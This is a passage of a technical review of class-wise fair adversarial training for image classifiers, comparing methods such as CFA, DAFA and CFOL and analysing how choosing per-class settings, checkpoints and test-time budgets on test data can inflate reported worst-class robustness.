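FRL and CFA use the model's accuracy on each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that it also matters which classes the model confuses. In one experiment they trained on "cat" with four other animals, and in another on "cat" with four kinds of vehicle. The cat images were the same, but "cat" was the hardest of the five classes in the first experiment and the easiest in the second.

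DAFA (distance-aware fair adversarial training) therefore takes weight mainly from the classes that a hard class resembles. Lee and colleagues first run TRADES for 70 epochs with shared settings. They then compute p_i(j), the average probability that the model gives to class j on attacked training images of class i. For each pair in which i is the harder class, meaning that p_i(i) is below p_j(j), they move the following amount of weight from j to i:

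λ · p_i(j) · p_j(j)

Every class starts with a weight of 1. The final weight W_k multiplies both the clean-image term of the TRADES loss and the training margin, so ε_k = W_k · ε. Lee and colleagues compute the weights once and keep them for the last 40 epochs.

Here is an invented three-class example with λ = 1. On attacked cat images, the model gives an average probability of 0.60 to "cat", 0.35 to "dog" and 0.05 to "truck". On dog images it gives 0.70 to "dog" and 0.03 to "truck", and on truck images 0.90 to "truck". "Cat" takes 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245 from "dog" and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 from "truck", while "dog" takes 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027 from "truck". The last column shows CFA's margins, treating the same probabilities as accuracies and using its TRADES constant of 0.3:

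| Class | Probability of correct class | DAFA weight | DAFA margin | CFA margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 1.290 | 10.3/255 | 7.2/255 |
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.782 | 6.3/255 | 8.0/255 |
| Truck | 0.90 | 0.928 | 7.4/255 | 9.6/255 |

"Cat" has the largest margin under DAFA and the smallest under CFA. DAFA also gives "dog" a smaller margin than "truck", although "dog" is harder, because "dog" is the class most easily confused with "cat". DAFA's weights always add up to the number of classes, so the average margin stays at 8/255. This makes DAFA's comparison with shared-margin TRADES cleaner than CFA's or FRL's.

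The constant λ has a large effect. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found:

| λ | Robust accuracy, overall | Robust accuracy, worst class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain TRADES) | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 26.1% |
| 1.0 | 49.1% | 30.5% |
| 1.5 | 48.4% | 32.0% |
| 2.0 | 47.4% | 29.3% |

DAFA's main comparison uses λ = 1 for CIFAR-10, even though λ = 1.5 did better on the worst class. DAFA leads CFA by 30.5% to 27.6% in that comparison, but would have been 1.5 points behind with λ = 0.5. For CIFAR-100 and for STL-10, a ten-class set with only 500 training images per class, DAFA uses λ = 1.5 because the hard classes there do especially badly. DAFA therefore has a per-dataset constant as well as per-class values.

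The length of the warm-up matters much less. Starting anywhere from epoch 10 to epoch 90 gave results between 29.3% and 30.6%. The shared β matters more than the warm-up, since DAFA improved the worst class by 4.6 points at β = 1 and by 9.2 points at β = 6.

### Should hard classes get larger or smaller margins?

The theory behind larger margins is easy to see in two dimensions or even one. Lee and colleagues consider two equally spread-out classes centred at +η and −η. Training with margins ε₊ and ε₋ has the same effect as moving each centre towards the other class by its margin. The best boundary lies halfway between the moved centres, at

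(ε₋ − ε₊) / 2

With η = 1, ε₊ = 0.4 and ε₋ = 0.2, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.1. It's now 1.1 away from the centre of the first class and 0.9 from the centre of the second, so the class with the larger margin makes fewer errors and the other makes more. (The sentence stating the theorem has this backwards, but the inequalities below it and the proof are right.)

Lee and colleagues checked this by training TRADES models with different pairs of margins to tell birds from cats. They tested all the models at 6/255. The class with the larger training margin did better on both clean and attacked images. The ten-class "deer" experiment by Xu and colleagues is consistent with this result.

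Wei and colleagues also combined theory with experiments, and concluded that different margins suit different classes. Their rule makes sense if the images in a hard class already lie close to those of other classes. A large margin then requires the model to give the same answer over a region that overlaps with neighbouring classes, and the model may fail to learn the hard class properly. The two-class model above can't show this, because it assumes that both margins are small enough to keep the classes apart and it has no third class that could interfere.

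Lee and colleagues' own results are the best evidence for this concern. When they applied only DAFA's margins to plain PGD training on all ten classes, worst-class robust accuracy fell from 18.3% to 15.2%, and worst-class clean accuracy fell from 64.6% to 54.9%. But larger margins had helped when they used PGD training on only birds and cats. They suggest the difference arises because plain PGD training never uses clean images, so with many classes, the model can assign the area around a hard class's clean images to a third class. TRADES has a separate loss term for clean images, which would prevent this.

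They tested the explanation with AVmixup, a training method that uses random points between each clean image and its attacked version. The larger margins raised its worst-class robust accuracy by about 2 points, to 16.4%. This supports the explanation, although ordinary PGD training still did better, at 18.3%.

The results from the two groups fit together better than their rules suggest:

| Base method | Change for hard classes | Worst class, shared settings | Worst class, per-class settings |
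|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | Smaller margins (Wei and colleagues) | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Plain PGD training | Larger margins (Lee and colleagues) | 18.3% | 15.2% |
| TRADES | Smaller margins and smaller β (Wei and colleagues) | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| TRADES | Larger margins (Lee and colleagues) | 21.3% | 23.6% |

For plain PGD training, both results favour smaller margins for hard classes. The results conflict for TRADES, where opposite changes to the margins each gained about 2 points. Wei and colleagues also changed β, and their margins needn't average 8/255, so the per-class differences in margin may not explain their gain. FRL also uses a TRADES-style boundary term, and its gains from larger margins fit Lee and colleagues' explanation.

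Researchers agree more about β. CFA reduces it for hard classes. Lee and colleagues also found that a large β for the worst class lowered clean accuracy without making the class more robust, so they use the same β for every class. In their "deer" experiment, Xu and colleagues likewise found that extra weight on boundary error raised clean error. The combined version of FRL still uses such weights, alongside larger margins.

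A statement like "class-specific margins improve robustness" can't be interpreted without the values. It could mean 5.6/255 for "cat" and 9.6/255 for "automobile", or the reverse. A replicator who guessed the wrong direction for plain PGD training might lose about 3 points on the worst class instead of gaining about 3, and could reasonably conclude that the original result was false. Reporting only the direction isn't enough, because the average margin and the base method also affect the result.

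A useful control would be to shuffle the ten margins among the classes. If the shuffled margins did as well as the originals, the match between class and margin couldn't explain the improvement. A run that gives every class the average margin would show whether varying the margins helps at all.

### How much comes from per-class settings

CFA also changes how the final model is put together. It averages the weights of successive versions during training and leaves out versions with low worst-class accuracy on validation images. Wei and colleagues report these worst-class robust accuracies for separate parts of the method:

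| | TRADES | Plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 21.7% | 20.1% |
| Per-class settings only | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary weight averaging only | 24.2% | 21.3% |

With TRADES, ordinary weight averaging, which treats all classes alike, adds slightly more than the per-class settings do. Complete CFA with TRADES reaches 26.5%, 2.3 points more than averaging alone. With plain adversarial training, the per-class margins add 2.7 points and averaging adds only 1.2.

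Lee and colleagues reran CFA with its original code and measured more combinations. They used a different attack and averaged three runs over several checkpoints, so the values differ somewhat from the originals:

| Training | Robust accuracy, overall | Robust accuracy, worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.9% | 20.4% |
| With ordinary averaging | 50.6% | 22.2% |
| With per-class settings | 49.8% | 22.6% |
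| With per-class settings and ordinary averaging | 51.0% | 23.2% |
| Complete CFA, with filtered averaging | 50.8% | 27.6% |

The full CFA method gains 7.2 points on the worst class, and 4.5 of those come from the last step, which replaces ordinary averaging with filtered averaging. The per-class settings add only 1.0 point when ordinary averaging is already in use. Without averaging, they add 2.2 points, but that gain is also rather uncertain because the runs without averaging varied by about 1.7 points.

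In this rerun, the per-class settings lowered overall clean accuracy from 84.1% to 81.7%, whereas smaller training margins normally raise it. Perhaps the per-class β values outweighed the effect of the margins, or training accuracy was high enough to push many margins above 8/255. A list of the ten final margins would show which explanation is right.

The filter doesn't give the same benefit on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, switching from ordinary to filtered averaging left the worst class at about 1.6% and reduced overall robust accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%. On STL-10, it made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, it added only 0.5 points to DAFA, possibly because DAFA's worst class is usually well above the 20% threshold and the filter has little to remove.

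In DAFA, most of the improvement comes from the loss weights. On CIFAR-10 with TRADES, changing only the margins raised accuracy on the worst class by 2.3 points, changing only the loss weights raised it by 6.8, and changing both raised it by 9.2. Changing only the margins gave similar gains on two other networks, 2.2 points on a PreActResNet-18 and 2.6 on a WRN-28. Each of these margin-only gains is only about twice the spread between runs, but their consistency across three networks makes the effect more believable.

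The CIFAR-100 results call for more caution. DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy from 1.3% to 2.3%, but each class has only 100 test images, so on average the model got one more image right in the worst class. Lee and colleagues also measure the improvement relative to the baseline, which makes it look much bigger because the baseline is close to zero. The gain on STL-10, from 7.7% to 10.7%, is more credible because that dataset has 800 test images per class.

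### Methods that vary weights or labels instead

Two other methods leave the training margin shared and vary something else. Zhi and colleagues proposed class-optimal distribution training, which gives each class a weight w_k in the loss. They object that earlier methods choose weights by rules of thumb and update them separately from the model. Their method instead looks for the weights that would make the average loss as bad as possible, and trains the model to reduce that worst case:

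min over θ of [ max over w of Σ w_k · R_k ]

Here R_k is the average loss on attacked images of class k. The weights add up to 1 and have to stay within a chosen distance of equal weighting, which Zhi and colleagues measure with the χ²-divergence (a sum of squared differences). For K classes, as long as no weight falls to zero, the solution has a simple form:

w_k = 1/K + c · (R_k − R̄)

R̄ is the average of the class losses, and c depends on the permitted distance and on how much the losses differ. A class with twice the excess loss gets twice the extra weight. The researcher chooses one distance for all classes, and the formula produces the K weights. Anyone rerunning the method needs that distance and the way of estimating R_k.

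Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, soften the labels by different amounts for different classes, an idea from their earlier conference paper. An ordinary label assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class, while a soft label spreads some of that probability over the other classes. In a first experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a probability of 0.8 on the correct class for every image, then with 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. With the per-class settings, robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while overall robust accuracy hardly changed (52.1% and 52.4%).

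Changing the labels can therefore improve the weakest classes by at least 6 points without changing their margins. This also helps in interpreting Lee and colleagues' results, since their largest gain came from the loss weights. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' first experiment requires the two probabilities and the list of classes treated as hard.

The full method takes its soft labels from a larger robust model, called the teacher, which guides the training of a smaller one. It divides the teacher's raw scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a lower temperature puts more of the probability on the top class. Zhao and colleagues give each class its own temperature and lower it for classes on which the smaller model has a high error. They also combine these temperatures with existing methods for per-class loss weights and margins, and report further improvement.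 For CIFAR-10, combining all three gives 30 per-class values, and the temperatures change during training.

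## How choosing settings and checkpoints raises the reported score

Researchers commonly choose these values by trying several and keeping the one that scores best, but that score tends to be too high. A value can score best because it suits the model or because the model happens to do well on the particular test images, and only the first advantage carries over to new images. Statisticians call this selection bias. It can affect any setting chosen by score, but it grows when researchers choose separately for each class, because each class has far fewer test images than the whole dataset.

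### How far luck can move a score

Suppose a model's true robust accuracy on some class is p, meaning the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of similar images. With n test images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The measured figure lies within one standard error of p about two thirds of the time. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class and CIFAR-100 has 100, which gives these standard errors:

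| True robust accuracy | All 10,000 test images | One CIFAR-10 class | One CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points | 1.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 20% | 0.4 points | 1.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 2% | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |

If several settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors for two settings, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Each additional setting increases the bias, but by less than the one before.

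### One choice for all classes, or one for each

Suppose a researcher uses the test set to choose among five values of the training margin, and the true robust accuracy is 50% on each of ten classes at every value. The test set has 1,000 images per class.

If all classes share one value, the researcher compares five overall scores, each with a standard error of 0.5 points. The best is too high by 1.16 × 0.5, or about 0.6 points. If each class gets its own value, the researcher compares five scores within each class, each with a standard error of 1.58 points. The best is then too high by 1.16 × 1.58, or about 1.8 points. This happens in every class, so the overall score is also about 1.8 points too high.

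The second bias is about 3.2 (√10) times as large as the first. In an overall score, good luck on one class partly cancels bad luck on another, which divides the standard error by the square root of the number of classes. A researcher who chooses a value for each class separately keeps the good luck in all ten, so the luck no longer cancels. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the ratio would be 10, and the bias in the same example would be 0.6 points for a shared value and 5.8 for separate ones.

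The worst-class score gains even more:

| How the researcher chose | Overall score | Worst-class score |
|---|---|---|
| One value, without looking at any scores | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| Best of five shared values | 50.6% | 48.6% |
| Best of five values for each class | 51.8% | 50.3% |

In the middle row, the researcher chose by overall score in one column and by worst-class score in the other. The true figure is 50% throughout. Without any selection, the worst-class score is too low, because the lowest of ten noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. Choosing class by class raises it by 2.7 points, although none of the five values is better than any other. That's as large as the gain CFA's per-class margins gave plain adversarial training. CFA computes its margins from a formula, so selecting lucky scores doesn't explain its result, but a paper with ten hand-picked margins would have to rule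 this out.

Both biases can be smaller in real experiments than in the example. All five models are tested on the same images, and an image that fools one will often fool the others. If the scores of different settings have a correlation of ρ, both biases are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves them, to 0.3 and 0.9 points, and leaves their ratio at √10. If one value is better than the rest, it is chosen more often on merit, and the bias shrinks further.

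The example also assumes that a class's setting affects only that class, but a larger margin for "cat" also changes the results for "dog". The ratio rises above √10 when one class gains at another's expense, because the overall score then varies less than it would with independent classes, and it falls towards 1 when all classes do well or badly together. A researcher who takes the best value for each class from five separate runs also has to train a new model with all ten values, and some of the gain that came from luck will disappear.

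Five possible values for each of ten classes give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Trying them all would take about 2,200 years at the speed of PGD training with weight averaging in Pan and Yao's benchmark. But if classes don't affect each other, five runs are enough to find the best combination. Each run uses one value for all ten classes, so the five runs give 50 class scores, and the best combination takes the highest-scoring value for each class. A paper could therefore truthfully report five training runs when its authors had effectively chosen from nearly ten million candidates.

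Using a formula to set per-class values removes most of this freedom. Trying five values of DAFA's constant λ produces five candidates, however many classes there are. Choosing λ by worst-class score can still inflate the result, since the best of five equally good values would gain up to about 1.5 points by chance on a CIFAR-10 class with 20% accuracy. Lee and colleagues didn't use the λ with the highest worst-class score in their CIFAR-10 comparison, so this bias can't account for much of DAFA's lead.

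### Early stopping

Saved versions of a model compete with each other just as settings do, and a run of 200 epochs can produce 200 of them. In ordinary training the choice hardly matters, because test accuracy usually keeps improving until the end. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training is different. Robust accuracy on the test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, while accuracy on the training images continues to rise. They call this robust overfitting. Converted from errors to accuracies, their results for PGD training are:

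| Dataset | Test budget | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The last column averages the final five epochs, which varied by about 9 points on ImageNet. The best checkpoints were chosen by test score, so chance inflates their scores a little. But chance can't explain much of an 8-point fall on CIFAR-10, where the standard error is half a point. Some form of early stopping is clearly useful.

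Choosing a checkpoint by its test score makes a comparison misleading when only one method benefits. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, which looked like a substantial improvement on PGD training. According to Rice and colleagues, that result relied heavily on taking the checkpoint with the best test score. When they ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and finished at 49.4%. When they chose a PGD checkpoint in the same way, with the same network and attack, PGD training reached 57.7%.

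Of the 21 methods Pang and colleagues examined, only TRADES and Rice and colleagues' own version of PGD training stopped training early. The TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. If someone originally chose epoch 76 by looking at test scores, anyone who reuses it is also using a checkpoint selected on test scores, even though the code fixes the stopping point in advance.

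Rice and colleagues also measured how much choosing a checkpoint on test data raises the reported score. They held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, trained a PreActResNet-18 on the rest, and used only the held-out images to choose a checkpoint. That checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. They concluded that choosing a checkpoint on the test set didn't cause significant overfitting to it, but still urged researchers to use validation sets.

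*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found similar results for language-model safety classifiers, which detect harmful prompts and text. It compared the checkpoint with the best test score to the one with the best validation score. On six tasks, the two differed by zero to 0.019 in F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed detections and false alarms. The difference was largest for toxic text, where the model did worst.

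Both checks are reassuring about overall scores. A validation set of 1,000 images works well for early stopping because robust overfitting is so large compared with the noise. It works less well when robust accuracy fluctuates a lot from epoch to epoch. Rice and colleagues also trained a model with extra images that another model had labelled. Its robust accuracy averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs, but its best checkpoint reached 59.8%. They attribute most of that gap to fluctuation between epochs. The best checkpoint may well be a better model, but its score is a less reliable guide to what the method usually produces.

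### The worst class moves more than the average

Worst-class accuracy can fluctuate even when overall accuracy is steady, as happened between epochs 108 and 110 of Wei and colleagues' plain adversarial training run. A rule that maximizes overall accuracy would choose epoch 108. CFA's rule maximizes the sum of overall and worst-class accuracy, which is 76.7 at epoch 108 and 80.7 at epoch 110, so it would choose epoch 110. That choice lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points and raises worst-class accuracy by 4.6 points, about twice what CFA's per-class settings added to TRADES.

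If these figures come from the test set, the 4.6-point difference is 46 images out of 1,000, which is more than three standard errors. Both checkpoints were also tested on the same images, so chance in which images were sampled is an even less likely explanation. The network probably did change in those two epochs, but a second run might not peak at epoch 110.

In the instructions published with their code, Wei and colleagues create a separate validation set but don't specify which images they use to choose the checkpoint that CFA reports. Choosing it on test images would bias the worst-class score upwards. For example, picking the highest worst-class score among ten equally good checkpoints whose scores have a correlation of 0.75 would add about 1 point. Choosing it on the validation images would leave the test score unbiased, but the choice would be noisy. At 25% accuracy, 100 images give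 a standard error of 4.3 points, slightly more than the difference between the two sums.

Later work has copied the rule without settling the question. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023), which introduced the soft-label method described earlier, selects every method's checkpoint by the mean of the two accuracies. The mean ranks checkpoints exactly as the sum does. The paper warns that this selection may make the baselines' scores differ slightly from those originally published. For CIFAR-100, it sensibly replaces the accuracy of the worst class with that of the ten worst classes, which is measured on 1,000 test images instead of 100.

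How much of a method's lead can come from the stopping rule? The best evidence is from Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*. Their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), draws more training images from the classes on which the model currently does badly. They compared it with plain adversarial training and two other methods on CIFAR-10, first stopping each run at its best overall robust accuracy on held-out images and then at its best worst-class accuracy. FOL concentrates on difficult images, and LCVaR on the classes with the highest loss. The test results are:

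| Method | Overall, stopped by overall accuracy | Worst class, stopped by overall accuracy | Overall, stopped by worst class | Worst class, stopped by worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.4% | 23.5% | 49.1% | 28.6% |
| FOL | 51.1% | 23.7% | 49.8% | 27.8% |
| LCVaR | 51.7% | 24.4% | 51.3% | 24.5% |
| CFOL | 50.1% | 32.0% | 49.4% | 32.6% |

Choosing the checkpoint by worst-class accuracy, instead of by the usual stopping rule, raises that accuracy by 5.1 points for plain adversarial training and by only 0.6 for CFOL, so CFOL's lead falls from 8.5 points to 4.0. Both rules use held-out images, so the gain doesn't come from test-set leakage. The baseline had a better checkpoint for the worst class, but the usual rule didn't select it. A paper that improves worst-class accuracy should therefore also report a baseline whose checkpoint was chosen for the worst class.

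Training runs differ as well, because each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. Pethick and colleagues ran both methods three times:

| | Plain adversarial training | CFOL |
|---|---|---|
| Overall robust accuracy | 51.6% ± 0.3 | 50.1% ± 0.1 |
| Worst-class robust accuracy | 20.7% ± 2.5 | 30.8% ± 5.2 |

With 1,000 test images, the standard error for CFOL's worst class is 1.5 points, so most of the 5.2-point spread comes from real differences between the trained models. The overall figure barely varies, which suggests that when one class does better, others do worse. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but it is much larger for the worst class than for the overall figure.

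Taking the best of three runs adds about 0.85 standard deviations on average. On these numbers, that would add 2.1 points to the worst-class score for plain adversarial training and 4.4 for CFOL. Applying the same rule to both methods would therefore favor the noisier one, adding about 2 points to CFOL's lead. In this case, though, CFOL's lead is larger in the three-run averages (10.2 points) than in the single-run comparison.

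Lee and colleagues avoided having to pick a checkpoint by deciding in advance which ones to average. Because class accuracies vary more than overall accuracy, they trained each model three times and averaged the last five epochs of every run, for a total of 15 checkpoints. For TRADES, the remaining spread was 0.2 points for overall accuracy and 1.2 points for the worst class. Averaging the last epochs penalizes methods that peak early and then overfit, so it doesn't quite measure the best model a method can produce.

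### How noisy is CFA's 20% threshold?

CFA uses a filter to choose which checkpoints to average, but with only about 100 validation images per class, the filter will often be wrong. A class with a true accuracy of 16% still passes about 17% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 24% fails about 15% of the time.

The filter uses the lowest of ten scores, which makes it stricter than it seems. If two classes both have a true accuracy of 24%, at least one falls below the threshold about 27% of the time. These mistakes don't bias the test score, because the filter never uses test images, and averaging over many epochs should reduce their effect. But because of them, two runs with identical settings can average different sets of versions.

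For its CIFAR-100 comparison, *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* sets the threshold at 2% accuracy on the worst tenth of classes. If the validation set again takes 2% of each class's training images, it has ten images per class, so a version passes if it classifies at least two of the 100 images in the ten worst classes correctly. A class with a true accuracy of 10% gets all ten images wrong about 35% of the time. Ten of the hundred classes could easily score zero together, and the filter would then reject a good version. This might help explain why Lee and colleagues found that filtered averaging did worse than ordinary averaging on CIFAR-100.

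### Rules that need no test images

A selection rule is legitimate if researchers can apply it without looking at the test images. It can be fixed in advance, such as "average the last five epochs", or it can be a procedure that runs on training or validation data. The same standard applies to per-class settings. CFA and DAFA compute theirs from training images and FRL uses validation images, so the formulas themselves leak nothing from the test set.

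Two papers from November 2026 show that a clear statement of how a checkpoint was chosen can be short. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) picks the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation data and states that it does not use the new measures it studies to make the choice. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) applies adversarial training to census records under a limit on unfairness between men and women. The researchers fixed the limits before looking at the test set. They chose the epoch with the lowest validation loss under attack from those that met the limit on validation data.

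A method can use validation data heavily without contaminating the test. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) repeatedly uses 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images to decide how much of each recent stretch of training to keep. Its method reached 49.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.4% for PGD training with early stopping. The held-out images in effect become training data, so a high score on them would not be evidence of robustness, but the test score still is.

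Settings chosen without the test set can still be poor. If a researcher picked ten separate margins using 100 validation images per class, differences of a few points in validation score between candidate margins would mostly be noise. The selection wouldn't inflate the test score, but the chosen margins might be no better than random ones.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) compares a graph neural network with a simpler linear model for detecting intruders in records of computer activity, using the same ten trained versions of each. The graph network has a large advantage when each run is scored at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but the two models are much closer when each run is scored at its final checkpoint or the one with the best test score. The validation data contain no attacks, and six of the ten linear models had their lowest loss at the first checkpoint. Choosing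 by validation loss gave the odd result even though it never used the test set, because that loss is only loosely related to detecting attacks.

### Papers that select on the test set

Some robustness papers disclose that they choose checkpoints using test data. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set under PGD-10, but also reports the final checkpoint, so readers can see the difference. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also selects by test accuracy under PGD-10 in some experiments, then evaluates with a stronger attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts. The stronger attack makes the robustness figure more reliable, but doesn't remove the selection bias, because the checkpoint was chosen on the same images.

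Pethick and colleagues normally used held-out data for model selection, but they used the test set when comparing CFOL with two larger published models, because those models had also been selected on it. CFOL's worst-class accuracy was 32.8%, against 28.1% for TRADES and 25.9% for PGD training. Selecting every model on the test set was fairer than giving only the published models that advantage, though the difference in noise between the methods could still favour CFOL.

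Using test results to set class weights doesn't automatically produce a better score. In one experiment, researchers trained a model, measured its robust accuracy on each class of the test set, and trained again with more images from the weakest classes. Robust accuracy on the worst class was 21.8% or 23.3%, depending on how strongly they shifted the sampling, compared with 23.5% for plain adversarial training.

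Nobody seems to have counted how many robustness papers use test data to choose settings or checkpoints. The closest audits cover neighbouring fields. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) examined 30 papers on finding faults in neural networks and judged that every one handled at least three of ten common hazards inadequately. Only a handful of those papers tried to make models more robust. *Where the Numbers Come From* found that two intrusion detectors, Orthrus and Velox, choose checkpoints by test results and that a third, MAGIC, chooses its alarm threshold that way. Several others, including Flash and NodLink, have rules that don't use the labels of the test attacks.

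### Does the reassuring evidence apply to the worst class?

However, researchers have reused the same image test sets for years, and this seems to have done little damage. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a new test set built to match the original as closely as possible. Published models scored lower on it, but the best ones increased their lead over older ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extends the result to ImageNet and attributes the drop in accuracy mainly to small differences between the old and new images.

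*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a further study of about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. The study again found little sign of overfitting, and because the organizers had fresh test data from the same source as the original, it avoided the problem of slightly different images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers the explanation that different models make many of the same mistakes, so trying many of them reveals less about the test set than the number of attempts suggests. In the example with five margins, this similarity corresponds to a high correlation ρ.

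The reply is convincing for overall accuracy, and the 0.2-point difference in Rice and colleagues' validation check is consistent with it. It applies only partly to the worst class. Similarity between models should reduce the bias there too, but these studies measured ordinary accuracy over whole test sets, and a single class has a tenth or a hundredth of the images. A bias too small to notice in an overall score could be three or ten times as large in a class score. That could matter because the per-class settings in CFA and the margins in DAFA typically gain 2 or 3 points.

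New test sets also can't detect luck in training, because a model from an unusually good run will probably do well on new images too. Someone who trains the method again may not get such a good run. For CFOL's worst class, the variation between training runs was over three times the standard error from the test images.

Even for overall accuracy, the evidence is incomplete. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* acknowledges that its experiments don't rule out every form of overfitting to a test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test data as common and notes that no earlier study had isolated its effect when researchers tune every model in a comparison that way.

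Checking the worst class's score directly would require several thousand new images of that class or tests on many models. With 1,000 new images and a robust accuracy of about 20%, the difference between the old and new scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a bias of 1 or 2 points in a single model would be hard to detect. Setting aside part of the training data before anyone chooses a margin or a checkpoint takes much less work.

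## Settings used when the model is attacked and tested

The per-class settings in FRL, CFA and DAFA affect only training, when researchers can use the labels, and the finished model applies the same weights to every image. A setting that still differs by class at test time is harder to justify, because its value must be chosen before the model predicts the class.

### Picking a setting by class at test time

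For example, a model might sort single numbers into two classes. Class A is centred at −1 and class B at +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker may move any input by up to 0.5. The model uses a shared threshold of 0, answering "A" below it and "B" above it. An A input withstands the attack if it starts below −0.5, as 69.1% do. By symmetry, the figure for B is the same.

Now give class A a threshold of +0.5 and class B a threshold of −0.5. The measured robust accuracy depends on how the evaluation chooses between them:

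| What decides the threshold | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (shared threshold of 0) | 69.1% |
| The true label | 84.1% |
| The label predicted for the clean input, kept fixed during the attack | 84.1% |
| The label predicted for the attacked input | 69.1% |

Choosing the threshold by the true label gives the defence part of the answer. With thresholds of +10 and −10, the score would be practically 100%, even though the output would hardly depend on the input. A leak that large would be obvious, but a gain of 15 points could pass for a real improvement.

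The evaluation in the third row never uses the true label, but it gives the same inflated figure of 84.1%, which is just the model's clean accuracy. It predicts a label for the clean input and fixes the threshold before the attack starts. A real attacker would submit only the altered input, so the model would never receive the clean one.

In the last row, an attacker who pushes an A input past 0 also switches the threshold to −0.5. The second step then always gives the same label as the first, so the per-class thresholds have no effect. Choosing a setting by predicted label is legitimate, but the attack has to target the whole procedure, including the step that chooses the setting.

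The test budget can also differ by class. In the following table, the figures at 8/255 are the ones Xu and colleagues found for two CIFAR-10 classes, and the others are invented:

| Robust accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| Cat | 40% | 17% | 6% |

When "cat" and "automobile" are both tested at 8/255, their average is 42% and the worst class scores 17%. If researchers tested the same model at 4/255 on "cat" and 12/255 on "automobile", the average would be 45% and the worst class would score 40%. The mean budget would still be 8/255, but the gap between the classes would shrink from 50 points to 10. Testing each class at its own training margin could have this effect with CFA, which gives hard classes smaller margins.

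Neither 45% nor 40% is a robust accuracy at 8/255, so neither should be listed alongside other papers' results at that budget. Unequal budgets can be justified, for instance if mistakes on one class are more harmful. Researchers should then list the budget beside each class and also report results at a common budget.

### The same problem in randomized smoothing

Researchers who work on guaranteed robustness have already had to deal with settings that change with the input. Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer can't change for any alteration smaller than

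R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

More noise allows a larger R but lowers accuracy, more for some classes than for others. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, cite an experiment in which accuracy on "cat" fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while accuracy on "ship" was still 68% at σ = 1. One response is to choose σ separately for each image, as Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) do in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* by adjusting σ step by step in whichever direction increases R.

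The guarantee no longer follows when each image gets its own σ, because Cohen and colleagues' proof compares an image with its neighbours under the same σ. In a two-dimensional counterexample from Súkeník and colleagues, a classifier outputs "1" within a distance of 1 from the origin and "0" everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), increasing σ keeps increasing R, and σ = 20 gives an R of about 77. The origin lies well inside that radius, so according to the formula it must also be classified as "0". But at the origin the method can select a σ below 0.25, which gives "1".

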